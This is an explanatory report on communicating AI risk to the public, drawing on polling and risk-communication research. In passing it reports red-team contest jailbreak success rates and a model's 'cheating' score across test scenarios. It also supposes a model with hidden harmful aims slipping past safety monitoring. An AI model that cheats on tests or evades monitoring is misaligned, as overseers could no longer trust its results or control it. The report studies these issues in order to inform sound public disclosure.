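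In response to that Verasight question, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to choose. In the same month, 68% of adults told Gallup they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI. Many people evidently feel they know about AI but have no opinion about who should judge its safety, so a communicator will often be giving them their first impression of the testers.

### Beliefs to expect

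In this table, "shown" means researchers asked about the belief more or less directly, "suggested" means the belief is a reasonable reading of answers to other questions, and "assumed" means the belief is plausible but none of these studies tested it.

| Belief | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Testing lowers the risk but doesn't remove it | Shown | Average answers close to "to a moderate extent" |
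| AI gives wrong or poor answers | Shown | The failures people mentioned most |
| Independent experts should test AI before release | Shown | 72% in one national poll, 89% in another |
| AI companies' safety proposals mainly serve the companies | Shown | 43%, against 9% who think they mainly protect the public |
| Failures are bad answers, not the result of earlier choices by the company | Suggested | People rarely mentioned design or release choices |
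| Failures are bugs that the company can fix | Suggested | Nearly half expected companies to deal with harms, some because "They built it" |
| A company that reports a risk is hiding a bigger one | Suggested | General distrust of companies' motives |
| A company that reports a risk is boasting about how powerful its product is | Assumed | None |
| "Tested" means that an official body has certified the system | Assumed | None |
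| A pass still counts after the model changes | Assumed | None |

The evidence that people believe a company can remove bugs from an AI model is weak, because someone can expect the company to deal with a problem without expecting a complete fix. If people believe this, they are probably thinking of ordinary software, where a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there is usually no single line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but then has to test it again. A company that says "We have fixed the problem" may therefore be promising more than it can deliver.

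The two beliefs about a company's motives lead people to distrust its honest reports of risk as well as its reassurances, though the polls don't show how common this is. People who think companies propose rules for their own benefit may still believe a company that admits a fault, since the admission could cost it money.

The beliefs about certification and permanence would be easy to check. A researcher could show people the sentence "The company tested this model and found the risk to be low", then ask whether the following are true, false or not stated:

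1. A government agency has approved the model.
2. The result will still apply after the next update.
3. The company found no failures.

All three are "not stated". Until someone runs this check, a communicator can guard against the first two beliefs by adding a sentence: "No government agency has approved this model, and the result covers only the version we tested in March." The sentence would need changing if an agency had approved the model. It is short enough to include even if few readers hold either belief.

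These findings may not hold in poorer countries. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of eight countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, in which people in developing countries were more enthusiastic about AI and people in richer countries were more worried. They also cite a large study in which differences between individuals mattered more than differences between cultures. Neither finding shows what people in Lagos or São Paulo think a safety test proves, or whether they would trust an American company's tester.

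The other major gap is that nobody in these studies read a real safety case or risk report. Hou and colleagues asked about testing in general, and the pollsters about companies and governments in general. Someone who says that testing helps "to a moderate extent" might still take "independent reviewers agree that the risk is very low" as a guarantee, or dismiss it because the company chose the reviewers.

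## Choosing words and numbers for small chances

People who know that testing lowers a risk without removing it still need to know how much risk is left. The usual ways of telling them often fail. Many readers take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three, and a warning that a risk has doubled can frighten people even if the risk is still tiny. Researchers have studied these misreadings with climate reports, drug leaflets, weather forecasts and intelligence reports, but none of their experiments used a statement about AI risk.

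### What people hear in "very unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines each of its likelihood phrases as a range of probabilities, so "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the phrases as defined. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on a panel report and asked what probability the panel's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of definitions, and others saw the range in the sentence itself.

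Volunteers who read "very unlikely" without a numerical range took it to mean a 33% chance, at the median. For those who saw the range beside the phrase, the median was 17%, still above the range's upper limit.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the phrase helped, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share of correct readings, according to Fordham University. It also brought readings in different languages closer together. This would help a company that publishes a statement worldwide, since Chinese readers' interpretations in *Lost in translation?* were further from the panel's definitions than British readers' were.

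The number that defines a phrase such as "very low" has to be in the same sentence. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, with the official numerical range for the probability phrase in brackets, in a pop-up box, in a linked table or nowhere. Readers' own ranges overlapped with the official one by an average of 32% when no range was given and 66% when it was in brackets. The pop-up and the table made little difference. In the climate survey, people opened the linked table only one time in eight, so an AI company that defines "very low" in an appendix should expect most readers to miss the definition.

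Anthropic's "very low" has no published range. If readers treat it like "very unlikely", some will think the company is admitting to a double-digit chance of catastrophe. Borrowing the climate panel's scale wouldn't help much, because its lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. A yearly chance of 1 in 200 and a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million would get the same label, although the first is 50,000 times the second.

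### "Common" and "rare" side effects

European drug regulators call a side effect "common" if it happens to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, and "rare" if it happens to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read about side effects in words or in numbers. People who read "common" estimated the chance of a side effect to be about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number did. For "rare", the gap was about 10 points.

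In one study of 120 patients taking statins, which *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* summarises, the average estimates were:

| Official word | Patients who read the word | Patients who read the number |
|---|---|---|
| Common (1% to 10%) | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Rare (0.01% to 0.1%) | 18.0% | 2.1% |

The patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of at least 180, and those who read the number overestimated it by a factor of at least 20. Answers in these trials varied widely, and a few very high ones can pull up an average. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and nearly all the trials used imaginary prescriptions. Still, Büchter and colleagues doubt that any word would work for rare events. In another study, patients took "almost never" to mean a 9.9% chance.

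The size of such errors also depends on how researchers ask. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a Scottish study, 54% of the public took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered with a frequency, but only 18% did when they answered with a percentage chance. People may also misread a word without changing what they expect to happen to them. In an English survey, *How does the side-effect information in patient information leaflets*, people's readings of the official words had little if any effect on whether they expected to have side effects themselves.

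The climate and intelligence studies don't show whether a writer who gives a number should also keep the word, because they compared words plus numbers with words alone. One of the drug trials compared words plus numbers with numbers alone, and Büchter and colleagues saw signs that the word weakened the effect of the number. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, graded 466 findings from health research and judged the evidence on this question inconsistent. A cautious writer would therefore give the number alone, except when readers will meet a phrase such as "very low" in the news anyway. That phrase needs its number beside it, if there is one.

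### Chance of what?

People can also misunderstand a number if they don't know what it refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about 3 in 10 days with conditions like these. New York was the only city where most people chose that answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area.

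These people understood the number 30% but didn't know which cases it referred to. Gigerenzer and colleagues advise experts to state this set of cases, called the reference class.

AI test scores often reach the public without an explanation of what the percentage refers to. A reader who learns that Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% for cheating might think that it cheats 8% of its users, or in 8% of its answers. Gray Swan defines the score as the share of test runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. That average could mean that the model cheated in about 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The difference matters to people whose work resembles one of those two scenarios.

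A writer can find most such gaps by asking four questions: chance of what, to whom, over what period, and given which safeguards? The table gives the answers for two invented examples, the pharmacy assistant and a claim about a catastrophe.

| Question | Pharmacy assistant | Catastrophe caused by an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of what? | Advice that could seriously hurt someone who follows it | An event that kills 1,000 people or more |
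| To whom? | Customers who ask about non-prescription medicines | Anyone, including people who never use AI |
| Over what period? | Each answer | Each year that this model is in use |
| Given which safeguards? | The filter is on, and pharmacists take the questions it holds back | Staff monitor the model, and nobody has stolen a copy |

The last row can change the number a great deal. Without the filter, the pharmacy's rate would be ten times higher. For AI, the first row needs the most care. Budescu and colleagues warn that people who disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt" change in an ocean current may seem to disagree about its likelihood. "Loss of control" and "serious misuse" have the same problem, so a company should say what would count as either one before saying how likely it is.

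### One attempt or one attacker

The unit matters most when someone is trying to make the system fail. In Gray Swan's November contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, but 26% of participants succeeded at least once. Even the most resistant model had a break rate above zero, so every model in the ranking failed at least once. From the same results, a company could truthfully say that 97% of attacks failed and a critic that every model failed.

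If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for hearing a belief in n interviews. For the contest's most resistant model (0.3% per attempt) and for the contest as a whole (2.8%), this gives:

| Attempts by one attacker | At 0.3% per attempt | At 2.8% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
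| 1 | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 3% | 25% |
| 100 | 26% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

The contest also shows why this table can't replace counting attackers. Participants sent an average of about 1,260 messages each. If the formula described them all, almost everyone who sent that many would have succeeded, yet 74% of participants never did. Some probably gave up early, and skill clearly varied. The formula overstates the danger from unskilled attackers and understates it from skilled ones.

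The 26% applies to people who entered a 12-day public contest and could attack any of 26 models, so it isn't the chance that a criminal would break one particular model. Criminals may also have months to try. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, points out that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets.

The right figure to give depends on the harm. For fraud, where each success hurts a few more people, the rate per attempt helps predict the total damage. If a single success could cause great harm, as with help to make a weapon, the public needs to know how likely anyone is to succeed, because one person who finds a method can share it. A short statement could include all three figures: "About 3 in 100 attempts worked. About 26 in 100 participants succeeded at least once, and every ranked model failed at least once."

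### Double a tiny risk

In 1995, letters to British doctors and reports in the media warned that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Büchter and colleagues recount that many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The absolute risk rose by 0.014 percentage points, from roughly 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000.

The 100% is a relative risk increase, which compares the new risk with the old one but doesn't show how large either is. *Evidence based risk communication*, a systematic review, found that people understood a treatment's effect more accurately from absolute figures. Relative figures also seemed more likely to persuade them to accept the treatment.

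A company can exploit this by giving relative figures for good news and absolute ones for bad news. The pharmacy chain could announce that its filter "cuts dangerous answers by 90%". If a cheaper model later raised the rate from 4 to 8 in 10,000, it could say that the change "adds only 4 dangerous answers in 10,000", without mentioning that the risk had doubled. The remedy is to give the rate before and after each change, as in "from 40 to 4 in 10,000" and "from 4 to 8 in 10,000".

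A small absolute difference can also mislead when attackers can try repeatedly. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against help with chemical weapons, attacks broke GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 2.3%. Sol's rate is 64% higher, or 9 more successful attacks in every 1,000 attempts. By the formula above, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once 51% of the time against Astra and 69% of the time against Sol, a difference of 18 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single attempt.

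### The same chance written differently

In 1997, the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that people judged a disease more dangerous if it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than if it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is almost twice the first. They seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group, which is called denominator neglect. Later results are mixed. Ancker and colleagues list five good comparisons of different denominators, and in four of them the denominator didn't affect how likely the event seemed.

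The evidence is better for the "1 in X" effect, in which people see 1 in 10 as a larger chance than 10 in 100. Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings that show it and 6 that don't, and they rate the evidence strong. But the effect is not reliable, since one team found it in only two of its five studies. In *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues found that "1 in X" was the most common way of stating a medical chance on the website of Britain's National Health Service.

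Comparing two risks written as "1 in X" takes an extra step, because a larger X means a smaller risk. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (2025), Ancker, Benda and colleagues report moderate to strong evidence that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match. So the pharmacy should write "40 in 10,000 without the filter and 4 in 10,000 with it" rather than "1 in 250" and "1 in 2,500".

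Readers also respond differently depending on whether a statement counts the people harmed or the people spared. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the same option was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% preferred it. Ancker and colleagues confirmed that such framing strongly affects risky choices and found moderate evidence that a harm seems more likely when a statement counts the people it happens to.

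"9,996 in 10,000 answers are safe" tends to sound better than "4 in 10,000 answers are dangerous". One precaution is to give both numbers: "Of every 10,000 answers, about 4 are dangerous and 9,996 are not."

### Chances that look like zero, and how they add up

People overestimate many small risks, as the statin patients did, but they may also treat a small risk as no risk. In a 1993 experiment by Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey, people bid for insurance against an unlikely loss. Some bid nothing, and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. The average bid would not have shown this split. If people react to AI risk in the same way, the same statement may leave some readers indifferent and others alarmed.

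People also find it hard to tell one tiny chance from another. Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 2001 that people were about equally worried by a chemical plant whether its chance of a fatal accident was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. They could tell such chances apart only when given a fairly detailed comparison to risks they knew. A company that lowers its estimate a hundredfold therefore can't expect the public to notice from the figures alone.

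Restating a yearly chance as a waiting time makes people more likely to misjudge the risk. In one experiment that Ancker and colleagues cite, adding "1 case per 3,500 years" to a chance made the threat seem smaller. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, a catastrophe is as likely this year as in any other year with the same risk. Writing this as "once in 10 million years" can wrongly suggest that the first catastrophe is that far away, and the period is far longer than any AI model will be in use.

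Small chances also add up. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, if it stays the same, comes to

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3% over 30 years. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested the effect of showing people such a total in a 1978 study of seat belts. They told some people that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips ends in a death, and others that a lifetime of about 40,000 trips carries a 1 in 100 chance of being killed. Of those who saw the lifetime figure, 39% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 10% of those who saw the figure per trip.

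The pharmacy could do the same calculation for a customer who asks 50 questions a year. At 4 in 10,000 per answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 2% in a year and 18% in ten years. These figures are based on each question carrying the same risk, so they will be too low for customers who often misspell drug names.

A 30-year total is harder to justify for catastrophic AI risk because developers replace their models within months, new models can do more, and safeguards may get better or worse. A writer should add up the risk only over the period the assessors' estimate covers. If the estimate is for one model in one year, the writer should say that later models will need their own estimates.

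### Counting cases and drawing them

Counts are most useful when a reader has to combine several probabilities. Suppose the pharmacy's filter catches 90% of dangerous answers and also holds back 2% of harmless ones by mistake. It would be easy to assume that an answer the filter holds back is probably dangerous. Counts show otherwise:

- Of 10,000 answers, 40 are dangerous, and the filter holds back 36 of them.
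- The other 9,960 are harmless, and the filter holds back about 199 of them.
- So 36 of the 235 answers it holds back, or about 15%, are dangerous.

If sabotage by AI models is rare, most alarms from a monitor designed to detect it will be false, even if the monitor is good. A report of "200 alarms" may therefore worry the public needlessly.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* reports a 2025 trial in which 329 students worked through problems like this one. When the problem used natural frequencies (counts like those above), 36.2% answered correctly, compared with 21.6% when it used odds and likelihood ratios. Psychology students showed no clear gain, and nearly two-thirds of all the students answered incorrectly even with the counts. A public statement should therefore give the result, "about 15 in 100 alarms are real", rather than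 leave readers to calculate it.

For a single probability, counts have no proven advantage over percentages. Ancker and colleagues found no good evidence that "10 in 100" seems larger or smaller than "10%", and studies disagree about which one people remember better. Most of the evidence they reviewed on recall and calculation was weak, partly because few studies were similar enough to compare. The pharmacy can still prefer "4 in 10,000" to "0.04%", because a count makes it easier to specify what the 10,000 are.

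An icon array is a grid of small symbols, one for each person or case, with the affected ones in colour. Ancker and colleagues rate three results as strong: a chance seems smaller as a full grid than as a number, it seems larger if the picture shows only the affected cases, and adding a full grid beside a count does not change how large it seems. A company could therefore reassure people about a 4 in 10,000 chance by showing all 10,000 symbols, and a critic could worry them by showing only the four affected ones. The fairest choice is the full grid with the count beside it.

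Grids are impractical for very small risks. A poster with a grid of 100 rows by 100 columns could show the pharmacy's risk of 4 in 10,000, but showing 1 in 10 million would take a thousand such posters.

### When there may be no defensible number

This advice assumes that someone has a number to give. Nobody can count how often a given kind of AI model causes a catastrophe, because none ever has and each new model differs from the last. Some other industries have standards that link a certain amount of safety work to a certain level of risk, but Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has none. A communicator without a number has three choices, and each has a drawback.

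One option is to give a rough range, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year". Voters have to weigh the risk against the benefits of AI and the cost of rules, and without a number they will imagine their own. A range also lets people see whether the estimate has changed and compare it with other companies' estimates. Budescu and colleagues argue that a statement should be as precise as the evidence behind it, and a wide range shows that the evidence is poor.

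A range can look like a measurement when it is a judgment, and a headline may quote only one end. The middle is misleading too. Many people would take 1 in 10,000 as the middle of a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, but if the two ends are equally likely, the overall chance is about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of that comes from the high end, so whoever publishes the range has to defend the high end most carefully.

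Another choice is a word with a defined limit, such as "very low, meaning below 1 in 10,000 a year". The assessors don't have to say how far below the limit the risk is, so they have less to defend than with a range. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer may be able to justify more confidence in a modest claim like this than in a claim of no risk. The developer can also build its safety case around the limit, so that critics know what the evidence has to show.

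Defining "very low" as below 1 in 10,000 hides any change below that limit. The risk could rise a hundredfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, and still be "very low". Reporters may also repeat the term without the limit. And the definition doesn't fully solve the problem of justifying a number, because assessors who can't defend any number can't defend 1 in 10,000 either.

The remaining choice is to describe the conditions for a catastrophe without saying how likely they are: "This model could cause a catastrophe only if it had harmful aims that our tests missed and it got past our monitoring. We have tested the monitoring against other models, but not against one trying hard to avoid it." This avoids presenting a guess as a measurement. Outsiders can check parts of the statement, and voters can see from it what to ask for next.

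A list of conditions doesn't tell readers how large the risk is. They can't tell whether to compare it with flying or with Russian roulette, and a company that only lists conditions can never turn out to be wrong. The list can also make the risk seem smaller or larger. A disaster that requires several failures may sound very unlikely, even if one hidden ability would cause all of them. A vivid account of the disaster may have the opposite effect, since Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about harm make it seem more likely.

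Every statement of the risk should include the conditions, because a number without them is hard to check. If the company compared the risk with a limit before releasing the model, it already has a rough number and should publish it, with the reasons for it. If it had no number, it should say so: "We can't put a number on this risk. That doesn't mean the risk is close to zero."

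## Saying how sure the assessors are

A doctor who tells a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease may have run many tests on her, or may only know that hardly anyone gets the disease. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) use this example in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* to separate probability from confidence. The doctor may give the same probability in both cases, but in the second has no evidence about this patient. Similarly, an AI company that rates a risk "low" may have strong evidence or very little, and readers can't tell which from the rating alone.

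### Two messages that sound like one

Friedman and Zeckhauser study national security decisions, where the distinction has had large consequences. In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush on al-Kibar, a Syrian site where reports suggested a nuclear reactor was being built. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme, but he reported this conclusion with low confidence because his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush's policy required an imminent threat before a strike, and he decided not to bomb the site.

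The strength of the evidence for a risk estimate can affect whether to wait for more tests, although in classical decision theory only the probability directly affects the choice. In an invented example, two AI models each have a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing some serious harm. For the first, long experience supports the figure. For the second, the assessors think there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and a 10% chance that its yearly risk is 1 in 100, which averages out to 1 in 1,000. Someone who had to decide today, for one year, could treat the two models alike. But if a month of testing would show which kind of model the second one is, it makes sense to wait for the result, whereas more tests of the first model would change nothing. Telling readers whether a risk is "low, well established" or "low, as far as we can tell" therefore helps them judge whether to decide now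 or ask which test is missing.

Friedman and Zeckhauser call this "responsiveness to new information". They count it as one part of confidence, along with the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. In their first survey experiment, each part separately influenced how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In their second, even novice forecasters could tell the parts apart.

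Readers do worse with a single label such as "moderate confidence" than when they are also told why the assessors are unsure. In Duke's *Probability and confidence* (2023), people read intelligence judgments about three military operations and misinterpreted the confidence levels, even when they saw a numerical range that varied with the level. In a later experiment with 510 people, Duke also explained why the analysts were unsure, and people's approval of the operations then matched the confidence level better.

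Doubts about the evidence can be a good reason to raise the risk rating itself, as they were for Anthropic in August 2026. But it is a mistake to assume that assessors who are unsure think the risk is high, or that assessors who rate the risk as low are sure of it.

### Ranges cost less trust than vague hedges

Communicators often worry that admitting doubt will make people stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In one version of the first experiment, everyone read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across all the topics in that experiment, average trust in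 the number on a seven-point scale was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with a verbal hedge.

Over the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the hedge lowered it by 0.55. If you picked at random one person who saw only the number and one who also saw the hedge, the first would trust the number more about 65% of the time. With the range instead of the hedge, that would be 54% of the time, where 50% means no effect. The hedge also lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had no measurable effect on it.

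The team then ran a test with 1,531 readers of a live *BBC News* article. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not significantly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who need hospital care. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and the hedge lowered it by 0.26. Only the hedge lowered trust in the source. A second study, with 2,309 British adults, included a forecast of the next week's deaths, which is closer to an AI risk estimate than a count of the unemployed is. In that study, the range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source.

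Other research is less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. They also cite studies of earthquake and climate projections in which some kinds of uncertainty raised trust, an effect they never found in their own experiments. Earlier work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, which van der Bles and colleagues discuss, may explain part of the conflict. Some of their participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and others as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Some thought an agency was being honest but doubted its competence. These reactions can average out to an effect near zero.

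The results may not hold for AI, for two reasons. Halving or doubling the unemployment range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was, so readers may not notice that an AI risk range spans a factor of 100. In another experiment, a range lowered trust in the number if it replaced the central estimate instead of accompanying it, and an AI company often has no central estimate it can defend. Adding only the word "estimated" wouldn't help, because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

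*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that when an event forecasters had called unlikely happened, those who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. When the event didn't happen, those who had used words kept more. A company that expects no accident therefore has a small incentive to say "very unlikely" rather than give a figure.

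### What people assume when nobody mentions the evidence

A range describes doubt about a number, but it usually leaves out doubt about the evidence behind that number. The pharmacy's 4 dangerous answers in 10,000 give a 95% range of about 1 to 10 in 10,000. That range accounts only for luck in the sample, and not for the testers' omission of misspelled drug names.

*The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials that tested labels for this second kind of doubt on 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic showing that eye protection cut the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%. In the second trial, the graphic labelled the evidence as high quality or low quality, or didn't mention quality.

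| Label on the graphic | Trust in the information (out of 7) | How effective eye protection seemed (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 |

The difference between "high quality" and no label could be due to chance, but "low quality" scored clearly below both. People seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. If this holds for AI, a company that publishes only "the risk is low" gets credit for strong evidence whether or not it has any. The label had less effect on what people planned to do. Those who saw "low quality" were less willing to wear eye protection in the first trial but not in the second.

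The wording of the label matters too. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, ran parallel trials in the United States and Norway, with 995 people in the final analysis. Participants read about a study of whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The correct conclusion was to be more unsure than sure. In the American trial, 21% reached it with no description of the evidence, 33% with the standard labels that medical reviewers use, and 37% with everyday language. In Norway, everyday language raised the share from 43% to 53%, though this could be due to chance.

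Some of the texts also included a margin of error, and 73% of the people who saw it misunderstood it. Adding it to the everyday description cut the share of correct answers to 28% in the United States and 37% in Norway, because more people wrongly concluded that the evidence was very uncertain.

It may help to say where the doubt comes from, as Duke found. *Differences in perceived sources of uncertainty in natural hazards science advice* (2024) interviewed 31 New Zealanders, from hazard scientists to people with no scientific training. The scientists talked more about formal models and likelihood, and the lay participants more about control and safety. If a company says only that it is "uncertain", some readers may conclude that it isn't in control of its model, when the company means that it has run too few tests.

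### When the assessors disagree

The trials of ranges and labels used a single source with a consistent message, so they don't show how the public reacts to experts who contradict each other. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama's advisers gave him very different probabilities that bin Laden was inside, and he later described his frustration with the discussion.

An average would be simpler but can hide disagreement between assessors. If one assessor puts the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200, which neither of them believes. The public also would not learn that the assessors differ by a factor of 100, or why.

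*Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* (Broniatowski, 2019) recommends looking for an overarching gist when experts disagree, a basic message that brings their views together. For METR and Anthropic's dispute over automated research, the gist could be: "Both think the risk of a catastrophe from July's models was low. The company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and METR thinks it may have." The second sentence is essential because without it a company could use the shared message to hide the criticism.

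### Choosing a format

The table compares four ways to state confidence, using invented statements from the pharmacy.

| Format | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range | "About 4 in 10,000 answers are dangerous (range: 1 to 10)." | Costs little trust | Leaves out doubts about the tests |
| A word for the quality of the evidence | "The evidence is weak, because we didn't test misspelled drug names." | Corrects the assumption that the evidence is good | Lowers trust in the number |
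| What would change the assessors' minds | "We will withdraw this figure if tests with misspelled names find more than 10 dangerous answers in 10,000." | Outsiders can check whether the chain keeps its word | Covers only the doubts that somebody thought of |
| A named dissent | "Our chief pharmacist expects the filter to miss more than this." | Shows that there is a dispute and whom to ask | One dissenter can look like half the experts |

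The experiments described here tested only the first two formats. A statement can combine several formats, but Holst and colleagues' results suggest that it should not include every doubt. A short text could give the figure, one judgement of the evidence and the main reason for that judgement, with the rest in a longer document. If the short text names a dissenter, it should also give the number of assessors who agree with that person.

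Barrett and colleagues have given the most specific advice for AI safety cases. They recommend a diagram with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence, with a short text explaining it. Agreement should count as high only if the reviewers have different incentives, so a panel of the developer's own staff wouldn't be enough. The diagram can come with a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator gives a verdict, explains whether the evidence is sufficient and identifies what evidence could disprove the claim.

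They wrote this advice for executives and regulators and haven't tested the diagram on the public. The calculated confidence in their example is low. They think this is realistic and expect it to prompt questions from the decision-maker. Someone who sees the diagram in a newspaper can't ask those questions and may conclude that the system is dangerous. They recommend testing such diagrams in randomised trials and keeping the designers out of the feedback rounds.

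Risk science, the general study of how to assess and communicate risk, offers a simpler format. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, report some consensus in that field that a probability should come with a judgement of whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. The judgement is about the strength of the evidence, not the quality of the assessors' work, so even a careful team should call its knowledge weak if it has little data. Explaining this could help with readers who mistake uncertainty for incompetence. Assessors could write, for example, "We tested this thoroughly, but the model is new and there is little experience to go on."

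AI researchers don't yet routinely say how sure they are of their results. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of AI hiring tools and found that 75% of results came without any estimate of how much they might vary. Their proposal, an AI Risk Report Card, still needs testing, so nobody yet knows whether it would help the public.

### Does admitting doubt give companies cover?

Van der Bles and colleagues note that some researchers have argued that openness about scientific uncertainty does "more harm than good". One fear is that it encourages denial. Climate sceptics have argued that predictions are too unreliable to justify costly action, and opponents of AI rules could quote a company's doubts in the same way. Another fear is that it helps companies avoid blame. A company that says the risk is "low, but uncertain" can claim to have been right if nothing happens and to have warned everyone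 if something does. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that decision-makers may exaggerate their hesitancy to avoid responsibility, and that experts who are too hesitant can lose influence to people who overstate their claims.

The experiments only partly address the first fear. In van der Bles and colleagues' study of immigration figures, people with negative attitudes towards immigration trusted the numbers less, but caveats affected them no differently from anyone else. But nobody in that experiment was campaigning against the figures, so it doesn't show what happens when an opponent quotes the caveats selectively.

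Leaving the doubts out also has a drawback, because people then assume the evidence is good. Schneider and colleagues point out that advice can be justified on weak evidence, for example when following it carries little risk. They suggest admitting that the evidence is weak and explaining the advice anyway, though they haven't tested whether this limits the loss of trust.

The objection about cover is strongest against vague statements such as "there is some uncertainty," which commit a company to nothing. Critics can hold a company to a specific statement such as "we will raise our rating if outside testers get past the monitoring." The company should also say which way it could be wrong. An estimate close to zero has much more room to rise than to fall, so saying only that "the risk could be higher or lower" gives a false impression of balance.

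Doubt counts against whoever has the burden of proof, as it counted against bombing the Syrian site at al-Kibar. If the developer has that burden, its spokesperson should say "we are not sure that this model is safe" rather than "we are not sure that it is dangerous".

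## Earning trust that depends on the evidence

A company that admits it isn't sure its model is safe may lose some of the public's trust. If its safety case is weak, the public should trust it less. A communications team that judges its work by how much people trust the company would still count this as a failure. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks increasing trust is the wrong goal.

### Trust in the trustworthy

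In her March 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill points out that people can trust too much or too little. Bernard Madoff's clients trusted a fraudster with billions. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine distrusted good medical advice and put children at risk of measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim".

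To place trust well, people need some evidence that whoever makes a claim is honest, competent and reliable in that particular matter. They can rarely check this themselves, so they depend on indirect evidence, such as an audit. According to O'Neill, audits and similar systems should both give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use.
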